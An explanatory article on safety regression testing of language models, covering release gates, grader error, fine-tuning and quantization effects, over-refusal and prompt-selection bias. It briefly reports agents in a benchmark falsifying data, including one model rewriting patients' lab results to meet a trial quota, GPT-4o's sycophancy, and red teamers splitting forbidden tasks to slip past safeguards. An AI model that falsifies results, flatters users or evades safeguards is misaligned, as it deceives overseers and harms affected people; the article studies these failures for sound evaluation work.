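# Safety regression testing for language models: what a release gate can and cannot certify

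## What a safety regression suite is and how it is used before release

Developers of language models run safety regression tests before they release a new version. They give a fixed set of safety prompts, called the regression suite, to the new version (the candidate) and to the one it would replace (the baseline, usually the version now in use). They then compare how often each gives an answer that breaks the safety policy. A safety regression is a fall in safe behaviour from baseline to candidate on the same test. The prompts fall into categories, each covering one kind of harm, such as harassment or self-harm. Before the test, the developer also writes down a gate, which is a rule that the results must satisfy before the developer may release the candidate.

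OpenAI and Anthropic publish such results in system cards, the reports that accompany their new models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. On a set of deliberately hard prompts, OpenAI found that the two models performed about equally, except for statistically significant improvements in the newer model on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity. Companies that build products on another company's model have reason to run their own suites, because the provider can change the model without notice.

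### Regression testing in ordinary software

Regression testing comes from software engineering. A programmer who repairs the shipping calculation in an online shop may break the tax calculation without touching that code, so teams keep their old tests and rerun them after every change. The glossary entry *regression testing*, from the software-testing company imbus, gives two standard definitions. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board defines it as a search for defects that a change has introduced or uncovered in unchanged parts of the software. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 also covers changes in the environment where the software runs. Under a note in the standard, whether a set of regression tests is sufficient depends on the item under test and on the modification, so even for ordinary programs no suite is sufficient for every change.

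A conventional software test pairs an input with the output the program must produce. For example, two books at £10 each, with 5% tax, must come to £21. If the program returns £20, something is broken, and the program will normally return £20 again when the test is rerun. That one failure is enough reason to hold the release until somebody explains it.

### What changes when the program is a language model

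Very little of that carries over intact. One reason is that a model picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). Depending on the model, the safety label changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the prompts, though some of these changes were only between the two less safe labels. Larger commercial models may be steadier, but they vary too. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran coding prompts three to five times each on several Claude models and found that the same prompt sometimes produced an answer that passed every check in one run and an answer that failed in another.

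There is also no single correct output to compare against, because a model can decline a request in many acceptable ways and a new version will almost never repeat the old one word for word. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a frozen suite for medical and other regulated products and states that the goal is "not to enforce identical text". The tester looks for a broken constraint, such as a weakened refusal or a leaked identifier. Finding one requires a grader to read each answer, compare it with the policy and label it as violating or not. The grader can be a person but, at the scale of thousands of answers, is more often another model. Graders make mistakes, which adds a source of error that a test checking for £21 does not have.

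The largest change is in what a failed test means. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) examined five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation on the simple task of sorting online comments into toxic and non-toxic. Across ten possible updates from one model to another, 10.9% of individual verdicts went from right to wrong. Even updates that raised overall accuracy nearly always made at least one correct verdict wrong. Those models are long out of date, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports the same mixture of higher averages and newly wrong answers on six benchmarks. It also reports that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicts which answers will get worse, so a developer who hoped to recheck only the doubtful prompts would have trouble finding them.

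If some answers always get worse, a rule that any failure blocks release would block every release. An overall average, however, can hide regressions concentrated in one kind of input. In one of the two datasets that Ma and colleagues used, for example, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the data but accounted for 90% of the regressions. They propose testing groups of similar inputs and counting a regression only when a group's score moves past a threshold. The categories of a safety suite are groups of this kind.

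### One prompt from start to finish

For example, the harassment category of a suite might include a prompt asking for an anonymous message that will make a colleague afraid to come to work.

The tester sends the same prompts to the new model and the baseline, with the same sampling settings and the same system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the conversation). The tester reruns the baseline instead of copying its score from an old report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

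The baseline declines and offers to help with a complaint to the manager. The candidate declines to write a threat, but then supplies a "firm note" that mentions where the colleague parks and when she leaves the building. The grader labels the baseline's answer as non-violating and the candidate's as violating, because the policy forbids intimidating messages even when the answer opens politely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes similar cases, in which the model refused the explicit request and then gave related operational detail. Some graders have a middle label for such answers. Larsen's scheme, for example, uses "refuse", "partial" and "comply", and a developer who adopts it must decide before the test whether "partial" counts as a violation.

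The candidate did worse than the baseline on this prompt, but one prompt does not decide whether it passes the gate. The tester counts the label with those of the other 499 harassment prompts. Across all 500, the candidate answered safely on eleven prompts where the baseline had violated the policy, and violated it on six where the baseline had not, so violations fell from 20 to 15. The tester divides each count by 500 to get the violation rate, the share of answers that break the policy, and compares the change from 4% to 3% with the gate.

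Suppose the gate allows no category to worsen by more than one percentage point. Statisticians call this limit a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening, fixed before the test, that still counts as no worse. Gates can also contain absolute floors. For example, Chishti and colleagues sketch a gate that requires a coding assistant to have a pass rate above 95% on database code, format structured output perfectly and commit no security violations.

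### Reading the results

The table below shows invented results for the whole suite, with one answer per prompt to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The last row shows over-refusal, which is when the model declines a request it should have fulfilled, on a separate set of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. The gate allows over-refusal to rise by two points.

| Category | Prompts | Baseline | Candidate | Change (points) | Allowed | Result |
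|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 500 | 20 (4.0%) | 15 (3.0%) | −1.0 | +1.0 | pass |
| Self-harm | 500 | 10 (2.0%) | 21 (4.2%) | +2.2 | +1.0 | fail |
| Illegal drugs | 500 | 45 (9.0%) | 24 (4.8%) | −4.2 | +1.0 | pass |
| Violent extremism | 500 | 15 (3.0%) | 16 (3.2%) | +0.2 | +1.0 | pass |
| *All four* | 2,000 | 90 (4.5%) | 76 (3.8%) | −0.7 | none set | |
| Over-refusal | 500 | 12 (2.4%) | 31 (6.2%) | +3.8 | +2.0 | fail |

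The candidate's self-harm violation rate more than doubled, but the combined row still shows an improvement, nearly all of it from illegal drugs. The rise in violent extremism is a single answer, which another run could easily reverse. The eleven extra self-harm violations are harder to dismiss, though chance could also explain some of them. A regression confined to one area is realistic. Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Mythos 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, though the model otherwise performed much like earlier ones.

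The over-refusal row is there because a model can lower its violation rate by refusing almost everything. In the invented case, some of the improvement on drugs may have come from the candidate refusing questions about drugs more broadly, including those from nurses and worried parents. The same tradeoff occurs in real models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

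Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports real results in a similar way, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, but it gives the percentage of harmless answers, while the invented table gives violations. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 answered 94.67% of harmful requests harmlessly, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, the previous release. It refused no benign requests, while Opus 5 refused 0.09%. Anthropic traced most of the gap on harmful requests to illegal substances, and noted that its grading was deliberately conservative. With the system prompt from the company's consumer app, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, at 99.53% compared with 98.54%. Readers of any such table therefore need to know which configuration the developer tested and whether people will use that one.

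A 4% violation rate on a suite does not mean that one conversation in 25 will go wrong. OpenAI, for example, built the hard prompts in its GPT-5.4 tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The candidate fails its gate twice on these results. The team should already have written down what happens after a failure, because once the results are in, a team with a launch date will be tempted to point to the combined row and explain away the self-harm row. Zhou asks organisations to tie thresholds to actions in advance, such as blocking the release or requiring further review, and notes that without such rules even well-designed tests may have no influence on practice.

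### What people confuse it with

A safety regression suite tests whether a new version of a model is less safe than the last. The result is relative to that baseline, so a candidate that matches an unsafe predecessor passes. The result also applies only to one developer's policy, prompts and grader.

A public benchmark compares different models. Anyone can run it on any model they can access, and a leaderboard ranks the scores. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), for example, has 40 scenarios for AI agents. A public benchmark can also serve as a regression test, which is any test that compares a model with a baseline, whoever wrote the prompts. The same paper compares nine models with their predecessors, four of which had successors that did worse, and recommends its scenarios as a regression test.

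Red teaming is the search for failures that nobody has yet written down. A skilled person or an automated attacker tries different approaches, adapting to the model's responses. According to Anthropic, outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that the policy allows individually. A fixed list of prompts, each scored alone, would not reveal this kind of failure. Zhou advises teams to add successful attacks to the regression suite as permanent test cases. OpenAI used both methods on GPT-6 Astra, rerunning jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) from earlier testing periods and testing the model with new automated attackers.

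Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets a stated requirement. A release gate normally lacks this independence because the developer writes the policy, picks the prompts, sets the margin and interprets the result. A developer can do all this honestly and well, but it is still judging its own product. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, though external evaluators also tested the model and informed the decision to launch.

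If a candidate passes, the developer can at least say that, on these prompts, under these settings and by this grader's labels, the candidate did not worsen in any category by more than the margin. Customers and regulators usually want to hear that the model is safe, or that its users will be no worse off than before. How far beyond the developer's narrower claim does the evidence extend?

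## When to run the suite, and how often new versions are less safe

A pass applies only to the configuration that the developer tested. The developer should therefore rerun the suite before releasing any change to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its system prompt or the software that runs it, even when making the change for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Change | How it can weaken safety | What to test |
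|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New data or training methods can alter any behaviour | Every candidate |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data (further training for one job) | The model becomes more willing to comply, including with harmful requests | The tuned model |
| Compressing the weights | Rounding errors can tip borderline refusals into answers | Each compressed copy, against its original |
| New system prompt | A different role or instruction changes how the model responds to the same request | The model with the new prompt |
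| Merged adapter (a small add-on set of weights) | The merge produces a model that nobody has tested | The merged model |
| Unannounced update to a hosted model | The provider changes the model or its software without telling customers | The live model, on a schedule |

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) follows their set-up with newer models. After one training pass through Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, three models received harmful requests with no attempt to trick them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of their answers averaged 0.30 for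 Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B, substantially higher than before tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a change in the same direction for LLaMA-2 and Mistral models after training on school maths problems, film reviews and code.

It is not obvious why maths problems should do this. *DataShield* (2026) compares models' internal activity before and after harmless fine-tuning. The tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had become more inclined to comply with both. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier work. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights, so later training could easily overwrite it.

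The effect varies widely, though. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models of one to eight billion parameters on several harmless tasks, then asked each 1,840 unsafe questions. On the four tasks with checkable answers, they picked the most accurate version of each model, as a real team probably would. The share of harmful answers rose in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but by less than three percentage points in eight of those. It fell in the other five combinations. Qwen-3-4B's share fell from an unusually high 27.0% to 8.5% after training on maths.

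The two largest rises are suspect because both came from Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions. Models tuned this way tended to answer the safety questions with a single letter too, and the grader labelled many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Results also depended on the choice of questions. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one public set of prompts and less safe on another. A team that fine-tunes a model therefore has good reason to test it again, but cannot assume that the result will be worse.

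### Compression

Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to fewer bits (quantization) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Early audits disagreed about the effect on safety. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Junyuan Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, compared with coarser compression.

Teams usually check whether the compressed copy is still good at its job, but this check can miss a loss of safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about seven billion parameters. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the quality score rose by eight points while refusals fell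 by 68, so a team that looked only at quality would have released it. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that at 3 bits, between 6% and 21% of previously unbiased answers became socially biased, and standard quality measures did not detect the change.

The number of bits is also a poor guide. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B became safer on jailbreak prompts, with compliance falling from 45.0% to 34.8%, although it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, which supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. The original went on to produce harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change.

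Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. On average, these had almost no effect, so the shifts came from the particular errors that one compression method makes in one model. Another common 4-bit format shifted neither Llama nor Qwen. Nobody can predict these shifts from a specification sheet, so each compressed copy needs to be compared with the original.

Some developers also compress the cache, the temporary memory where a model stores its intermediate calculations for the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 520 harmful requests. DeepSeek-7B refused 93.8% with an uncompressed cache, 91.9% with a 4-bit cache and 47.7% with a 3-bit cache. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate stayed high at 3 bits but fell from 93.1% to 40.6% at 2 bits. Compressing the cache doesn't change the weights, so a team that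 reruns its suite only for new weights would miss these drops.

### System prompts, adapters and silent updates

A new system prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, but it can change the results, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (ODCV-Bench) provides further, indirect evidence. In two of its scenarios, a model analyses experimental data that may miss a statistical threshold. The same models cheated in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The scenarios differ in other details, so the role alone may not explain the gap.

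Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned their models by training adapters while leaving the original weights fixed, so their mixed results apply directly to a model with one adapter. Developers can also merge several adapters into one model, and adapters that pass separately could still fail together, though this risk is inferred from the fine-tuning results rather than measured. Adapters designed to protect safety need testing too. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts an adapter after training to preserve refusals, usually reduced harmful answers in the same experiments. But for Qwen-3-8B trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary adapter.

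Some agents update themselves while they run. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists adapters, memories and workflow rules among the things such an agent can change, and cites evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make it less safe. These updates have no release date to prompt a test, so the operator has to decide when to run the suite.

Customers who use a model through a provider's API (the interface that connects their software to the model) have much the same problem. Chishti and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4 in which the share of generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. They also cite Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors in up to 16% of requests. In their own small test, a database function written by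 Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one check the next day, though chance could explain that.

All of these examples concern working code or correct output, not harmful answers, but refusals are probably affected too. A customer can run a short suite on a schedule and record the model name and time of each run. Saving the answers also helps, because the old version may no longer exist after a silent update. The customer then can't rerun the baseline, but can still give the old and new answers to the same grader.

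### How often new versions are less safe

Retraining is the largest change, and the one developers most expect to bring an improvement. Three recent studies compare successive versions of the same models, and in seven of the 16 upgrades they cover, the newer version did worse on safety.

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated attacker started from 400 harmful requests and reworked them over 200 rounds, keeping whatever worked best against each model. Its final attacks drew harmful answers 21.3% of the time with Gemma 1, 19.0% with Gemma 2, 33.7% with Gemma 3 and 12.3% with Gemma 4.

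Mitra ran the attacker three times on each model, and every run on Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But three runs per model are too few for a difference between two models to reach statistical significance at the usual threshold of 0.05. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them completely separate the high results from the low ones. A split this clean would therefore occur by chance at least 2 times in 20, which is a p-value of 0.10.

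The attacker also tailored its prompts to each model, since attacks that worked on one generation rarely worked on another. The four models were therefore tested on different prompts. A simpler part of the study, closer to a regression suite, used the 400 original requests unchanged. Gemma 3 answered 11.3% of them harmfully, compared with 5.2% for Gemma 2 and 4.6% for Gemma 4. This supports the main result, but it rests on one run per model and a small grader. A larger grader checked 46 answers that the small one had labelled harmful and agreed on only 34. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training, but cannot rule out other changes in data or method.

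For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, for four models and later for their successors. Human raters scored each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The attack success rate rose from 19% to 27% for GPT and more than doubled for Claude, from 9% to 19%. The paper reports these increases as 8% and 10%, but they are percentage points. The rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell by seven and five points.

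The GPT result depends on what counts as a success. The published rates match the share of ratings that were at least "mildly harmful". If only "moderately harmful" or worse counts, the GPT rate fell from 15.2% to 12.7%, while the Claude rate still rose from 5.7% to 8.2%. GPT-4o refused outright in 63% of ratings and GPT-5 in fewer than 1%, so GPT-5 was mostly giving harmless answers where GPT-4o had refused. A panel of 17 people rated the older generation and a separate panel of 12 rated the newer one, so some of the increase could come from stricter raters.

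ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent will cheat to meet a target. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Each model faces the 40 scenarios in two wordings, and four models grade its actions. Misbehaviour rose in four of the nine upgrades, but only two of the nine changes exceeded sampling noise. Both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. Severity scores fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro. At least three of the four graders agreed on 96.5% of runs, although no person checked their verdicts. According to the paper, its scenarios cannot show how often agents misbehave in real use.

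The table below gives the rate of harmful answers or misbehaviour for each upgrade. The tests differ, so the rates are comparable only within a row. The changes may differ slightly from the differences between the displayed rates because of rounding.

| Study | Upgrade | Older | Newer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra | Gemma 1 to 2 | 21.3% | 19.0% | −2.3 |
| | Gemma 2 to 3 | 19.0% | 33.7% | +14.7 |
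| | Gemma 3 to 4 | 33.7% | 12.3% | −21.3 |
| Ford and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | +8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| | Pixtral 12B to Large | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| | Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 39% | 34% | −5 |
| ODCV-Bench | Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| | GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| | Kimi K2 0905 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
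| | Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| | Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| | GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| | MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| | Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Seven in 16 is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the next upgrade will be less safe, because the researchers chose which families to test, several families appear twice, and many of the differences could be chance. But a developer who skips the suite because they expect newer models to be safer is relying on a trend that these studies do not support.

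### Regressions that an average hides

In the Gemma study, an overall improvement hid a regression on misinformation. Over the two upgrades from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the overall attack success rate fell from 19.0% to 12.3%, largely because cybercrime attacks almost stopped working. The success rate for misinformation attacks rose from 16.7% to 52.8%, though the size of that increase is uncertain because the three Gemma 4 runs varied widely on misinformation.

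Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, found a similar case in emotional support. This is not a harm category, but averaging can hide a drop in the same way. They scored models out of ten on nine dimensions, including advice restraint, which means holding back advice when a user mainly wants someone to listen. From gpt-4.1 to gpt-5, the advice restraint score fell by 2.44 points, while the average of all nine fell by only 0.32. On the study's wider scoreboard, gpt-5's average was level with its predecessor's or slightly higher.

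A single dimension counts for a ninth of the average, so a fall of 2.44 in one lowers the average by just 0.27. The dilution grows with the number of categories. In a suite with 16 equally weighted categories, an eight-point rise in one category's violation rate would raise the average by only half a point.

Looking at the dimensions separately also helped Huang and colleagues find a remedy. Adding an instruction to reflect and validate, and to give advice only on request, raised gpt-5's restraint score by 3.46 points, although the gain was about 1.6 with two other graders. A developer who fixed the regression this way would need to run the whole suite again because the system prompt would have changed.

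## Choosing the categories and prompts

A suite can reveal a regression only in behaviour that its prompts test. Developers have to choose those prompts before they know how the next model will fail, so they usually begin with a list of what their models must not do.

### From policy to categories

The categories normally come from the developer's content policy. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists six kinds of harmful content: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The suite needs prompts for each category, and the grader needs the full policy, because the word "harassment" alone does not settle whether a cruel restaurant review counts.

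The developer must also decide how finely to divide the policy into categories. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two principal GPT-5 models, showed a statistically significant regression from GPT-4o on threatening hate but not on non-violent hate. A single category covering both could have hidden the regression. But narrower categories require more prompts overall, because each category needs enough to distinguish a real change from chance.

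Nobody writes prompts for a harm that the policy leaves out, which is a particular risk when a model gains new abilities. ChatGPT agent could browse and act on the web, so OpenAI wrote or refined rules on gambling, regulated goods, private data and financial transfers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the new model did better than OpenAI o3 in all 11 categories of a disallowed content test. But it refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, while an earlier agent, Operator o3, refused 98%. A suite that tested only disallowed content would have missed that regression.

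Gaps of this kind are common in published tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only risks their designers had already identified. Only 72 state which risks they leave out. A team can at least list what its own suite leaves out, such as images, long conversations and languages other than English, so that nobody later assumes the model passed a test that was never run.

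### Where the prompts come from

Specialists can write prompts by hand, aiming each one at a particular clause of the policy, including harms that no user has yet attempted. This is slow, and an invented request may not sound like a real one. For Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the messages. Anthropic's newest suite on influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, turns 16 of these scenarios into 160 conversations.

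Public prompt sets are free, and outsiders can use them to repeat the test, but anyone can train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which screen messages rather than answer them. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 91% on 1,300 public prompts and only 34% on 145 that the researchers had newly written. It had probably adapted to the public sets or trained on some of their prompts. The new prompts may have been harder, but every other model lost less accuracy on them.

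A developer with many users can collect conversations in which its own models answered badly. Prompts from these conversations have realistic wording and context, and the developer doesn't have to guess what people will ask. A small company may not have enough of these conversations, or permission to use them. Choosing prompts that earlier models failed on also biases the comparison between the old model and the new one.

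Incidents are another source of categories and prompts. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 includes a sycophancy test that uses fixed messages likely to elicit the behavior. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, where lower is better. An incident proves that a failure can happen in real use, but a suite built only from incidents would cover only harms people have already noticed.

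A new team will probably have to start with handwritten and public prompts, then add failures and incidents as they occur.

### When a suite becomes too easy

A test eventually saturates, meaning that nearly every model scores close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. This happens because models improve and developers train them on the kinds of request that earlier models handled badly.

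By July 2025, ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 in six of the eight categories of the Standard set, OpenAI's older test of disallowed content, and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two. A score of 1.000 means that no answer broke the policy. OpenAI wrote that the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of incremental changes and introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, with longer conversations resembling those of real users. The hard prompts in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tests, which were built around its models' weak answers, come from the Production Benchmarks.

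The table below shows the three categories that appear under the same name in both sets. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent and o3 as equal on the Standard set, but their scores differed on the harder set.

| Category | ChatGPT agent, Standard | ChatGPT agent, Production | o3, Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.779 |
| Non-violent illicit activity | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.739 |
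| Violent illicit activity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.838 |

A saturated set is still useful in regression testing. It takes little effort to run, and if a candidate fails prompts that every recent model has passed, something has gone badly wrong. But easy prompts will not reveal that a model has become easier to persuade if it still refuses blunt requests. When OpenAI reported the GPT-5 models' Standard results, it commented only on small differences on personal data, which it did not consider meaningful. The Production Benchmarks revealed the regression on threatening hate and another on exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual outputs to be low severity.

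The Production Benchmarks contain long conversations, but the earlier turns are fixed and the candidate model writes only the last reply. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user reacts to each answer. They cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, including areas where earlier tests had saturated. The grader checks every reply, so the tests can catch a model that answers safely at first but unsafely after twenty messages. OpenAI also replaced its old jailbreak test with one in which attackers adapt over several turns. On the old test, gpt-5-thinking had scored at least 0.995 in every category.

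Simulated conversations make the comparison less exact. After the first reply, the candidate and the baseline receive different messages, because the simulated user responds to what each has written. One model may get an easier conversation, so the tester needs many conversations to average out differences in difficulty.

Harder tests saturate too. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. GPT-6 Astra already scored 99.99% on a replacement, introduced with GPT-5.6, that tests whether users can override higher-priority instructions. Developers will therefore probably have to keep writing new tests for as long as they release new models.

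### Why the suite needs harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything passes any test made up only of harmful prompts. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a public safety benchmark that scores refusals as safe, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received a perfect 1.00 only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores don't measure how the models themselves would have answered, and a test with only harmful prompts can't detect whether the same filters would block legitimate questions.

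The suite's harmless prompts can show whether a model refuses requests it should answer, and they work best when they resemble the harmful ones. If a prompt in the drugs category asks how to hide a sedative in someone's drink, its harmless partner might ask how to tell whether a drink contains one. Questions about cooking would be of little use, since hardly any model refuses them.

Anthropic covers the same policy areas and languages in its harmful and harmless sets, so its results show whether a safety improvement also makes a model refuse more harmless requests. The consumer-app system prompt that made Claude Fable 5.1 safer also raised its over-refusal rate from 0% to 0.34%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 0.59% to 1.54%. All four models that Anthropic tested with and without the system prompt refused more harmless requests with it. The increases are small, and many developers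 would accept them, but testing only the harmful set would not have revealed them.

A model can be unhelpful without refusing. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI looked for excessive or judgemental caveats as well as refusals, and plotted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Harmless prompts are just as important when refusals fall. Google notes that its newer models answer some prompts that older ones wrongly refused, and a tester who counted only refusals would mistake this improvement for a regression.

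### The bias in challenging prompts

Challenging prompts are test prompts that developers choose because earlier models answered them badly. They avoid saturation, but they can make a new model look safer than the old one when it is not.

Suppose a developer has a pool of 1,000 harmful prompts. On half of them, the old model fails with probability 0.6 and the new model with probability 0.2. On the other half, the probabilities are reversed. Each model fails on 40% of the pool on average, so they are equally safe.

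The developer runs the old model once and keeps only the prompts it fails. On average, this keeps 300 from the first half and 100 from the second. The developer then collects new responses from both models on these 400 prompts.

| Prompts | Kept | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 300 | 180 (60%) | 60 (20%) |
| Second half | 100 | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |
| *All kept* | 400 | 200 (50%) | 120 (30%) |

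The new model now appears 20 percentage points safer because three quarters of the kept prompts come from the half where the old model is weak, and most of the prompts that would expose the new model's weakness are gone. Reusing the old model's original answers would distort the comparison further. It failed every kept prompt the first time, so its failure rate would be 100%. Running the old model again corrects for chance failures in the first run, but not for the lopsided choice of prompts.

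The same bias can hide a real regression. Suppose a different candidate fails 30% of the first half and 80% of the second. It fails 55% of the whole pool, so it is less safe than the old model. But on the 400 kept prompts, it would fail 170, or 42.5%, and appear to improve on the old model's 50%.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in tests of reading and reasoning. They used each of 18 language models in turn to filter out easy questions, then ranked all the models on what remained. Nearly every model fell several places when it was the filter, and none rose. They also examined questions that people had written specifically to make RoBERTa-large answer incorrectly. Most models did no better than chance on these, but RoBERTa-large did markedly worse than chance. These models are small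 and old, but the bias comes from how the researchers chose the questions, so it would affect newer models too.

OpenAI built a fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attackers instructed to defeat its past models. On this set, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are "expected" because the attackers targeted past models. Astra may well be more robust, as OpenAI believes, but the gap on this set is not a fair measure of how much more.

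The most direct remedy is to stop choosing prompts by the baseline's failures alone. In the example, the developer could keep every prompt that at least one of the two models fails. The chance of this is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68 in both halves, so the developer would keep 340 prompts from each half, and both models would fail 40% on a fresh run. But the suite would then change with every candidate. It is more practical to collect failures from several unrelated models, preferably excluding the baseline. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of models in this way, although they warn that it costs more.

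The developer can also keep a random sample of the original pool, including prompts that the old model passed. If a candidate improves on the challenging prompts but not on the random sample, the way the prompts were selected may explain the improvement. It also helps to red team the candidate and add the prompts it fails, as long as both models then answer the new prompts afresh. These measures make the comparison fairer, but they do not make a hard suite a reliable predictor of behavior in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction of large changes in real use only 54% of the time.

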